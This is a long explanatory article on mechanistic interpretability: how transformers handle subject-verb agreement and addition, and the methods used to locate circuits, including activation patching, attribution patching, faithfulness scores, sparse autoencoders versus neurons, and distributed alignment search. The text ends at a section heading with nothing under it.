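# How language models process sentences and do arithmetic: locating and editing the mechanisms

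## Language models, agreement and addition: what is being studied

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that the piece that came next gets a higher probability. They don't program in the rules of English grammar or a method for adding two numbers, but language models still put "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and "578" after "347 + 231 =". Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to identify which internal parts produce such answers. Researchers change parts of a running model to see how the output changes, and they call the set of parts that carries out a task a circuit. Some also edit the model, altering its weights to change one behaviour and leave the rest as they were.

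### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A convenient example is *Pythia*, a family of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for research, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has 32 layers. Suppose it receives the prompt "The keys to the cabinet".

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives a typical vocabulary size of 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Most common words are one token each, while a rarer word such as "preposterous" may be split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The five words of the prompt are common, so we assume each is one token.

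The model has learned an embedding, here a list of 4,096 numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this description and compares the stream to a communication channel, because all the layers communicate through it and it does no processing itself. At the start, the five vectors are separate, and the one at "cabinet" does not depend on the word "keys".

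Attention heads change that. A head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, and this model has 32 of them in each layer. For position *i* a head computes

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W

where *j* runs over all positions up to and including *i*, xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, and W is a matrix, fixed after training, that determines what the head copies. The weights aᵢⱼ sum to one. The head obtains them by comparing the vector at position *i* with the vector at each position *j*, so they differ from prompt to prompt. If a head working at "cabinet" gives most of its weight to "keys", the fact that "keys" is plural can reach the last position. By some route it has to get there, because the model's prediction comes from the vector at the last token, and the noun at that position is singular.

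The other half of a layer is a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on one token position at a time. An MLP neuron is a single unit in this block. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The result, the neuron's activation, determines how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed vector back to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. In this model that ratio gives 16,384 neurons per layer and about half a million altogether. (In the usual design the MLP comes after the attention heads of its layer. In Pythia the two run in parallel.)

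After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at "cabinet" into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / Σ exp(logit of each token in the vocabulary)

The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 3, "are" is about 20 times as probable. One run of the model from tokens to logits is called a forward pass. To write longer text, the surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

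Since heads and neurons only add to the stream, and the unembedding is linear, the logits are a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. (Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, complicates the sum slightly.) A researcher can therefore calculate how much a given head contributed directly to the difference between the logits for "are" and "is". The sum doesn't show indirect contributions. A head in layer 5 may matter mainly because it changes what a neuron in layer 20 computes, and detecting this requires an intervention.

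### Are or is: the agreement test

In English, a third-person present-tense verb agrees in number with the head noun of its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The subject is usually close to its verb, so a program that matched the verb to the nearest noun would be right most of the time. It would be wrong after "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular but the head noun, "keys", is plural. Linguists call an intervening noun of the opposite number an agreement attractor. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so looking back a fixed number of words will not always work either. To get the verb right in every case, a program needs some record of which noun is the subject.

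Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned this into a test for neural networks. The network sees a sentence up to the verb and has to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. They took about 1.35 million such problems from Wikipedia and didn't need to label the subjects, because the verb in the original sentence gives the answer. Their network was an LSTM, an older design that reads words one at a time and updates a running state. Trained only on this task, it made errors on 0.83% of the sentences. This low error rate overstates its grasp of syntax, because a version that saw only the nouns still got about 95% right. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, errors rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, and with four attractors they reached 17.6%. An LSTM trained only to predict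 the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach the rule.

That conclusion has not held up for transformers. Chang and Bergen, who surveyed more than 250 studies, report that these models consistently give grammatical continuations the higher probability, though their performance on long-distance agreement still varies with the particular nouns and verbs. More recently, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested five open models on prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet". Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.8% and Gemma-2-2B 99.6%, but Qwen3-1.7B scored only 43.2%. The low score may reflect the scoring method rather than poor agreement, because where possible they counted an answer as right only if it ranked first in the whole vocabulary,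 and "The keys on the cabinet" can continue grammatically with either "were" or "that".

Interpretability researchers usually avoid this problem by comparing only two tokens. Kisako and colleagues use the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and they run each prompt alongside a partner, "The key on the cabinet", for which the correct answer gives this difference the opposite sign. The two prompts form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one element and so call for different answers. Most of the model's internal activity is the same for both prompts, and any difference must come from the number of the subject or from the few other things that distinguish "key" from "keys".

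### Sums, and what counts as one answer

The arithmetic counterpart is a prompt with two operands, such as "347 + 231 =". A transformer of this kind has no separate input for quantities. Numbers arrive as text, and tokenisers cut them up in different ways, as the token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) illustrate:

| Model family | Tokens for 9 | Tokens for 10 | Tokens for 99 | Tokens for 100 |
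|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma, Qwen | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral, Phi | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Mistral and Phi use one token per digit plus one for a leading space. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that early Llama models split every number into digits, while newer ones, like the latest open GPT models, have a token for each number of one to three digits. GPT-style tokenisers split longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45, and the groups do not line up with thousands and units.

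*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) argues that the way a tokenizer splits numbers changes the task of addition. Llama 3 or Pythia receives four tokens (347, +, 231, =) and has to produce 578 in a single forward pass. Qwen 2 or Gemma 2 receives eight tokens and produces 5, 7 and 8 in three passes, each of which can draw on the digits already written. A random guess among valid tokens has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right when the answer is one token and a 1 in 10 chance for each digit when it is three, so the odds of getting the whole answer right are the same. In training, however, a model that emits digits gets a separate correction for each one, while a model that emits whole numbers gets no credit for a nearly right answer.

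To test this, they trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on three-digit addition, independently varying whether the input and the output were split into digits or kept as whole numbers. They wrote digits units first, so that each carry went to the next digit written. Whatever the input format, models that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably, and models that wrote whole numbers did not. The accuracy of the best checkpoints supports the claim less clearly. Models that used digits for both input and output reached 100%, against 85.3% for those that used whole numbers for both, but the two mixed designs were almost equal, at 98.9% for digits in and whole numbers out and 98.6% for the reverse. The evidence that the output format matters therefore comes more from the course of training and from the models' activations just before the answer. In models that wrote whole numbers,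 all three digits of the result were present in these activations by the last layer, while in models that wrote digits, only the next digit was clearly readable.

Ordinary text puts the hundreds digit first, so a model that writes one digit at a time has to account for carries from digits it has not yet written. For example, 347 + 252 = 599, but 347 + 253 = 600. Changing one input digit changes every digit of the answer, because a carry from the units reaches the hundreds. Llama 3 writes the answer as a single token, so only one output token changes. Gemma 2 writes each digit as a separate token, so all three change, and the first already depends on the carry.

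Few studies take this into account. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models of both types without mentioning the difference.

### Why these two tasks

Agreement and addition are attractive to study mainly because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance and can define an error exactly. A sum is either right or wrong, as is a choice between two verb forms, whereas a summary can be poor in many ways. Test material is also easy to generate. A template and a list of nouns yield hundreds of minimal pairs, and sums need only a random number generator.

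Researchers also simplify the tasks to limit interference from other factors. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used prompts of exactly four tokens with a one-token answer, and kept only those that the model completed correctly. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, left out every sum with a carry in their main experiments, and their four models scored between 98.5% and 100% on the remaining sums. A mechanism found on correctly answered prompts explains how the model succeeds, but it may have little to do with why the same model gets a harder sum wrong.

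### Arithmetic is a small part of mathematics

"Maths" in a language model can mean different tasks, and results about one do not carry over to another. Kisako and colleagues separate computation with given numbers, as in (2+3)\*4, from algebra with symbols, as in (a+b)\*c, and from word problems, where the model must first work out from a story what to compute. Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.0% on three-term expressions such as "2 \* 1 + 3", 85.2% on the same kind of sum in number words ("two times one plus three"), and 11.4% on grade-school word problems.

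Qwen3-8B did worse than Llama on the bare sums (90.8%) and much better on the word problems (36.8%). Part of that gap may come from how the models split numbers into tokens, because only the first token of the answer was scored. For an answer of 18, that token is the whole number in Llama but just the digit 1 in Qwen.

These low scores also reflect the test's format, which requires the model to answer at once. In ordinary use, a model can write out intermediate steps, and it runs another forward pass for each token, which can use everything written so far. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes frontier models as dependent on excessive written reasoning even for plain arithmetic, and proposes a number format meant to reduce the need. Mathematical reasoning over many written steps also includes choosing an approach and noticing mistakes,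 which are not part of the circuit for adding two numbers.

Most research on agreement and addition examines a single forward pass, often for a single output token. Researchers need models with downloadable weights because they cannot swap activations through a chat window. Most of the models they use have between 70 million and about 13 billion parameters, though Nikankin and colleagues and the *Modular Arithmetic* study both include a Llama 3 model with 70 billion. Many are base models, which have been trained to predict the next token but not tuned to act as assistants.

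The strongest systems of late 2026 do far more than agreement and addition. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof, 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, is correct. A circuit for agreement or addition explains one small step in a much smaller model and does not explain work of this kind.

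## What it means to locate a mechanism

Locating a mechanism in a language model means making a causal claim that changing a particular component changes the behaviour in a predictable way, while changing most other components does not. For "The keys to the cabinet", the claim might be that one attention head carries the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) to the last position. If so, replacing that head's output with its output for "The key to the cabinet" should make the model more likely to predict "is".

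Showing that a model's activations contain a piece of information is much easier than showing that the model uses it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations. Suppose the vector at "cabinet" has two coordinates that are both +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and later layers use only the first. A probe on the second coordinate will be right every time, yet overwriting that coordinate will never change the verb. A real residual stream has thousands of coordinates, which leaves plenty of room for information that later layers don't use. When Baeumel and colleagues found that all three digits of a sum were readable just before the answer, that alone showed only that the digits were present.

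### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces a component's value in one run with its value from another run. It needs a minimal pair and a single number m that summarises the answer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the plural prompt, x, and record m.
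2. Run it on the singular prompt, x′, and save the component's value, a′.
3. Run x again, but overwrite the component's value a with a′. Everything after that point recalculates.
4. Subtract the m of step 1 from the new m.

The result is the component's indirect effect:

IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value by hand. With invented numbers, let m be 3 for the plural prompt and −3 for the singular one. If overwriting one head brings m down from 3 to 1, its indirect effect is −2, a third of the distance between the two prompts.

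Unlike patching, ablation doesn't need a partner prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's value to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. The two can give very different results. For example, a component's value might be 5.2 after plural subjects and 4.8 after singular ones, with an average of 5.0. After a plural subject, zero ablation changes the value by 5.2. Nearly all of that change is unrelated to grammatical number, and later layers may break because they have never received a zero there. Mean ablation changes the value by 0.2, and patching changes it by 0.4. One argument for patching, which *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeats from earlier work, is that the component takes only values that real inputs produce.

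The partner prompt also limits what patching can find. If the partner of "347 + 231 =" is "347 + 232 =", a component that represents only the hundreds digits has the same value in both runs, so swapping it does not change the output, even if the component is important for the sum.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can run in either direction. Putting the singular value into the plural run tests whether the component is necessary to keep the behaviour. Putting the plural value into the singular run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Both scores can be written as a share of the distance between the prompts:

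necessity = (m of plural run − m after patching) / (m of plural run − m of singular run)

sufficiency = (m after patching − m of singular run) / (m of plural run − m of singular run)

Take two heads, A and B, that both receive the number of the subject, and again let m be 3 and −3 in the unpatched runs. What patching A alone reveals depends on how the later layers combine the two heads (all numbers invented):

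| How later layers use A and B | m, plural run with A swapped | Necessity of A | m, singular run with A swapped | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "are" only if both carry plural | −3 | 100% | −3 | 0% |
| "are" if either carries plural | 3 | 0% | 3 | 100% |
| They add the two equally | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

A researcher who ran only the necessity test would miss both heads in the second row, because each compensates for the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, links the choice of patching direction to this kind of OR logic. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the opposite case with a toy circuit for the phrase "Nobel Peace", in which a head brings "Nobel" forward and a neuron combines it with "Peace". The necessity test identifies the word embeddings, the head and the neuron. The sufficiency test identifies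 only the neuron, because restoring the head without "Peace" is not enough, while the neuron's restored value already includes the head's contribution.

"Sufficient" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. The neuron restores the answer only because the rest of the model still turns its activation into a word.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Exact patching takes one run per component. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has about half a million neurons, and each counts as a separate component at every token position, so a five-token prompt would take about 2.6 million runs. Researchers therefore usually estimate the indirect effect from gradients. The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes with small changes in a, and a single backward pass computes it for every component.

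Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the size of the swap:

IE ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken in the run on x

Marks and colleagues compute this estimate with two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. The estimate assumes that m is linear between a and a′, which is often false. Suppose m equals 3a until a reaches 1 and then stays at 3. If a = 2 and a′ = 0, the true effect is −3. But m is flat at a = 2, so the gradient there is zero and attribution patching estimates an effect of zero.

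Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient over N points between the two values:

IE ≈ (a′ − a) · (1/N) Σₖ ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken at a′ + (k/N)(a − a′), for k = 0, …, N − 1

With N = 10, five of the ten points in the example have gradient 3 and five have gradient 0. The average gradient is 1.5, and multiplying it by −2 gives the correct −3. Marks and colleagues found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most components of a small Pythia model but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

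The same idea works for edges, the connections between components. Since components add their outputs to the residual stream, the output u of an earlier component is one term in what a later component v reads. Patching the edge from u to v changes that term for v alone. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect as (u′ − u) times the gradient of m with respect to v's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combined this with integrated gradients, averaging over Z runs whose token embeddings lie between e, those of x, and e′, those of x′:

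score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · (1/Z) Σₖ ∂m/∂(input of v), with the gradient taken at embeddings e′ + (k/Z)(e − e′), for k = 1, …, Z

On subject-verb agreement, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) found good circuits at a size where plain edge attribution patching found poor ones. The plain version probably did worse because it missed one crucial edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

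### Testing a whole circuit

These scores rank components or edges, and the top of the ranking is a candidate circuit. Adding up individual effects doesn't show that the candidate works, because components can cover for one another or matter only in combination. The test is to ablate or patch everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour is left. With C for the circuit, M for the full model and ∅ for the model with every component ablated,

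faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient. A score of 1 means that the circuit gives the same average m as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than ablating everything. Completeness tests whether the circuit is necessary, by applying the same formula to the rest of the model with the circuit ablated. The ideal completeness score is 0, since nothing outside the circuit should be able to perform the task.

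Suppose the full model has m = 3 on plural subjects and the fully ablated model has m = −1, a default preference for "is". Two invented circuits might score as follows:

| Circuit | m, circuit only | Faithfulness | m, rest only | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.70 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.20 | −0.8 | 0.05 |

Circuit A reproduces the behaviour, but so does most of the model outside it, so deleting A would not remove the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. The model needs circuit B for agreement, but a description of B alone would leave out most of how the model gets from "keys" to "are".

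Published circuits can score low on faithfulness, as B does. In one case study of agreement, Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the number of parts small enough to label by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. A diagram of such a circuit may be right about each part, but the circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the effect. A circuit with a low score can still give the right answers. If m is 3 in the full model and 0 in the ablated one, a faithfulness of 0.21 leaves m at 0.63, and the circuit still makes "are" nearly twice as probable as "is".

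Scores can also exceed 1. If circuit A had m = 4.6, its faithfulness would be 1.4, meaning the researcher had left out components that work against the right answer. A negative score means that the circuit alone does worse than no circuit. Whether 1.4 is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two measures, each covering many circuit sizes. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher for circuits that help performance. The second is the area between the curve and the line at 1, where 0 is best and overshooting counts as an error. This measure suits explanations of the whole computation, including the parts that hinder performance. Faithfulness is also an average over prompts, so a circuit with m = 5 on one prompt and m = 1 on another would score exactly 1 if the model had m = 3 on both.

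*Have Faith in Faithfulness* shows that checking whether a new circuit contains the same parts as one researchers worked out by hand is no substitute for testing its faithfulness. In indirect object identification, a well-studied task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For this task, the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the hand-found nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. On a task about choosing a larger number, the equivalent circuit reached 51%.

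### Heads, neurons or features

All of this requires a list of components to choose from. Attention heads are few and easy to patch, but one head can have several functions. MLP neurons are much smaller units, but for a long time most researchers considered them a poor choice because a single neuron is often "polysemantic", meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their representations.

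Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the overlap. Researchers train a small auxiliary network to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. An encoder calculates how active each feature is:

f = g(W(x − c) + d)

where W, c and d are learned and g is a non-linear function, traditionally one that sets negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector:

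x = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features don't capture. Training penalises both the error and large f, so that most features are zero on any given input. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as x has dimensions, and the error still made up between 1% and 15% of the variance in x.

The sparse feature circuit method treats the features and the errors as parts of the model. For each minimal pair, it saves all the feature activations, estimates each one's indirect effect with integrated gradients, averages the effects over examples and keeps the nodes above a threshold. It then does the same for the edges. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on agreement, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Human raters also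 found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. The errors weaken this comparison because each one counts as a single node but is a whole vector of unexplained activity. Removing the errors in the residual stream also severely disrupted the model.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the comparison was unfair to neurons for another reason. Earlier work had treated the coordinates of the vector that an MLP block adds to the stream as "neurons", but the block has already mixed its neurons together to produce that vector. Arora and colleagues used the activations one step earlier, where a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a meaning that arbitrary directions lack. The team tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same four kinds of agreement sentence, with 300 minimal pairs to find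 each circuit and 40 new ones to evaluate it. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores.

RelP, a different gradient method, closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders. It treats the non-linear parts of the network, such as the attention weights, as constants during the backward pass. It needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients Arora and colleagues had used needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. They ran these evaluations on the original model, so the simplification affects which neurons they selected but not how they scored them.

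This is strong evidence that a circuit for agreement can be found without a learned dictionary, but weaker evidence that people can understand the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they traced a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons, from which they picked by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer. Changing those of the group labelled "state" did not, though its neurons' descriptions fitted the task just as well.

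Several studies from late 2026 extend the case for neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single job. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through another Qwen model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. If the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, it matters less that the weak ones are hard to describe.

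Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, answer three standard objections to interpreting neurons by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. The first objection is that neurons mix concepts, but a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, makes the same contribution for two inputs with little in common, adding the word "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The second objection is that neurons in different layers are not comparable because representations change from layer to layer. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. They concede part of the third objection,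 that facts are spread over many neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Not everyone accepts this. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on context. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. That worry matters more when auditing a model for unknown dangers than when studying agreement, where the behaviour is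 defined in advance and faithfulness measures what is missing. For studying agreement, neurons look like a reasonable default, and using a feature dictionary should require evidence that it adds something.

### Searching for a variable

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a behavior, but not what those parts represent. To test a claim such as "this vector stores whether the subject is singular or plural", a researcher needs a hypothesis about the variable and a way to change that variable alone. The variable need not correspond to a single neuron or a ready-made feature.

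Distributed alignment search learns the direction from the hypothesis itself. The researcher first writes down a small causal model of the task. In one for two-digit addition, the units digits determine a carry, and the carry and the tens digits determine the rest of the answer. Then comes a pair of inputs. Mueller and colleagues give the example of 17 + 25, which has a carry, and 30 + 47, which does not. If the first sum received the carry of the second, the answer would be 32 instead of 42. The method looks for directions r₁, r₂, … in a hidden vector h, all at right angles and of length one, such that replacing only the part of h along them,

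h_new = h + Σᵢ ((h′ − h) · rᵢ) rᵢ

makes the language model answer 32 as well. Here h comes from 17 + 25 and h′ from 30 + 47. Training adjusts the directions until such swaps succeed as often as possible. The score is the share of test pairs on which the language model and the causal model give the same answer after the swap.

The directions are trained to produce the predicted output, so success on the training pairs proves little, and the test has to use other pairs. If the test fails, the model may not have the variable, or it may store the variable in a form that no set of straight directions can capture.

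### Which methods recover what

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in their paper, compares methods for both jobs on the same models and data. Its tasks include indirect object identification, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, and multiple-choice science questions. Agreement is not among them. For circuits, the scores below give the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, so lower is better:

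| Method | Arithmetic | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of vectors, no intervention | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching on edges | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.00 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. Node circuits did badly partly because the scoring counts all of a node's outgoing edges. The method that doesn't intervene on the model includes an edge when the vector one component writes resembles the vector another reads. It did reasonably well on arithmetic but no better than chance on the hard questions. On indirect objects in the same model, it did worse than chance, scoring 0.83 against 0.74 for random circuits (lower is better).

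Surprisingly, exact patching of every edge did not always beat the estimates. On the indirect-object task, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in a small Qwen model, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together.

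Distributed alignment search performed most consistently at locating variables, as expected, since it was the only method that used the hypothesis to build its features. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than the plain coordinates of the hidden vector. This does not settle the dispute about MLP neurons, because the benchmark uses "neuron" for any coordinate of any vector. On simple multiple-choice questions, distributed alignment search recovered the position of the right answer with 91% accuracy at the best layer of Llama 3.1.

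The carry was harder to locate. Distributed alignment search reached 65% at its best layer in Llama 3.1, compared with 45% for swapping the entire vector, and Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success. In Gemma 2, which splits numbers into digits, every method was at chance. So the benchmark has an almost perfectly faithful circuit for arithmetic in Llama 3.1, but its methods found hardly any trace in that model of the carry that pupils learn at school. The model may add in some other way, or it may store the carry non-linearly.

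A follow-up competition offers some support for looking at non-linear methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions in training were substantially better at locating variables. But these gains don't necessarily show that the language model represents the variables. A flexible enough function can compute a carry from the two operands by itself, in which case the swap would succeed even if the language model had never represented one.

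## How models track whether a subject is singular or plural

To predict the verb after "The keys to the cabinet", a model must detect that "keys" is plural, carry that information to the last position despite the singular noun "cabinet", and use it there to make "are" more probable than "is". It could do this with an internal variable for grammatical number. Changing only that variable should then switch the verb for any subject and leave the model's other predictions mostly unchanged. The model could instead use thousands of separate associations, such as one from "keys" to "are" and another from "dogs" to "are", with no shared part for a researcher to change. Experiments since 2019 favour the first explanation and suggest that the variable is compact, although models also carry information about number in other ways.

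### Two number units in an LSTM

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) gives an early detailed account of how an LSTM, rather than a transformer, tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. The study took a network trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn, and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Only two units had a large effect by themselves. Removing unit 776, the plural unit, lowered accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" from 92.0% to 48.0%. Removing unit 988, the singular unit, lowered accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" from 87.2% to 54.2%. Each removal had little effect on sentences with the other kind of subject.

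An LSTM unit updates a stored value C at every word t:

Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ C̃ₜ

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and C̃ is a new candidate value. To hold the subject's number across "near the cars", a unit needs f close to 1 and i close to 0 until the verb arrives, and both number units behaved roughly this way. A third unit, 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them. Its connections pushed the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. The LSTM therefore seems to preserve the number until the subject's verb arrives, which requires some record of sentence structure.

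The rest of the network also encoded number, but that of the most recent noun. When the verb directly followed its subject, these other units were enough, and ablating any single unit did no harm. After "the boy near the cars", they encoded plural even though the subject is singular. Lakretz and colleagues found that units 776 and 988 almost always had the right number even in sentences the LSTM got wrong, so the errors may come from interference by the other units.

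In a transformer, an attention head at any later position can copy the subject's grammatical number from the word "keys", so no unit has to hold it from word to word. The open questions are which heads do this and how the model represents the number as it is passed along.

### When something separates subject and verb

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, took up the problem for transformers, chiefly GPT-2 in five sizes. They built prompts in six sentence structures, swapped the number of the subject, and measured each neuron's indirect effect on the ratio between the wrong and the right verb's probability. (Their "neurons" are coordinates of each layer's hidden vector, not MLP neurons.)

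The effects formed two patterns across the layers. When the verb directly followed its subject, as in "The athlete confuses", the effects kept growing towards the top layers. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to zero at the top. Another model, Transformer-XL, had the same two patterns, while XLNet, which trains on reordered sentences, had only one. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement. A similar study, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022), also found that neurons encode short-range and long-range agreement differently.

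The two mechanisms need not reflect two rules of grammar, because the second may be the first with an added step. In "The athlete", the subject is the last token, so the information about whether it is singular or plural is already at the position where the model predicts the next word. When another word follows the subject, an attention head has to move that information to the last token.

The feature circuits of Marks and colleagues fit this reading. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, their circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") has two pathways. In one, features detect the main subject's number and promote matching verb forms in general. The other starts with the same detectors, but features that respond to the start of a prepositional phrase or relative clause help move the number information to the end of the clause. The circuit for agreement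 across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") shares over 85% of its features with this one. Both circuits overlap less with those for adjacent subjects and verbs, which still contain many of the same number detectors. The 85% figure covers only the strongest features because it comes from the small circuits drawn for labelling by hand.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the routes in the same model by how many times attention has to move grammatical number between positions. The "0-hop" route handles a verb right after its subject and needs no such attention. On a "1-hop" route, attention moves the information directly from the subject to the last token. On a "2-hop" route, separate singular and plural features in layer 2 have competing effects on whether a later plural-verb feature turns on or off.

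Most of the number features at the subject were high for plurals and low for singulars. Features that were high for singulars appeared in only one dataset, the one with long relative clauses. So this model seems to mark plurals and represent singulars largely by the absence of that mark, which is enough to distinguish two values. A search for a "singular neuron" at the subject might therefore fail even in a model that handles singular subjects well.

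### One direction for English and Spanish

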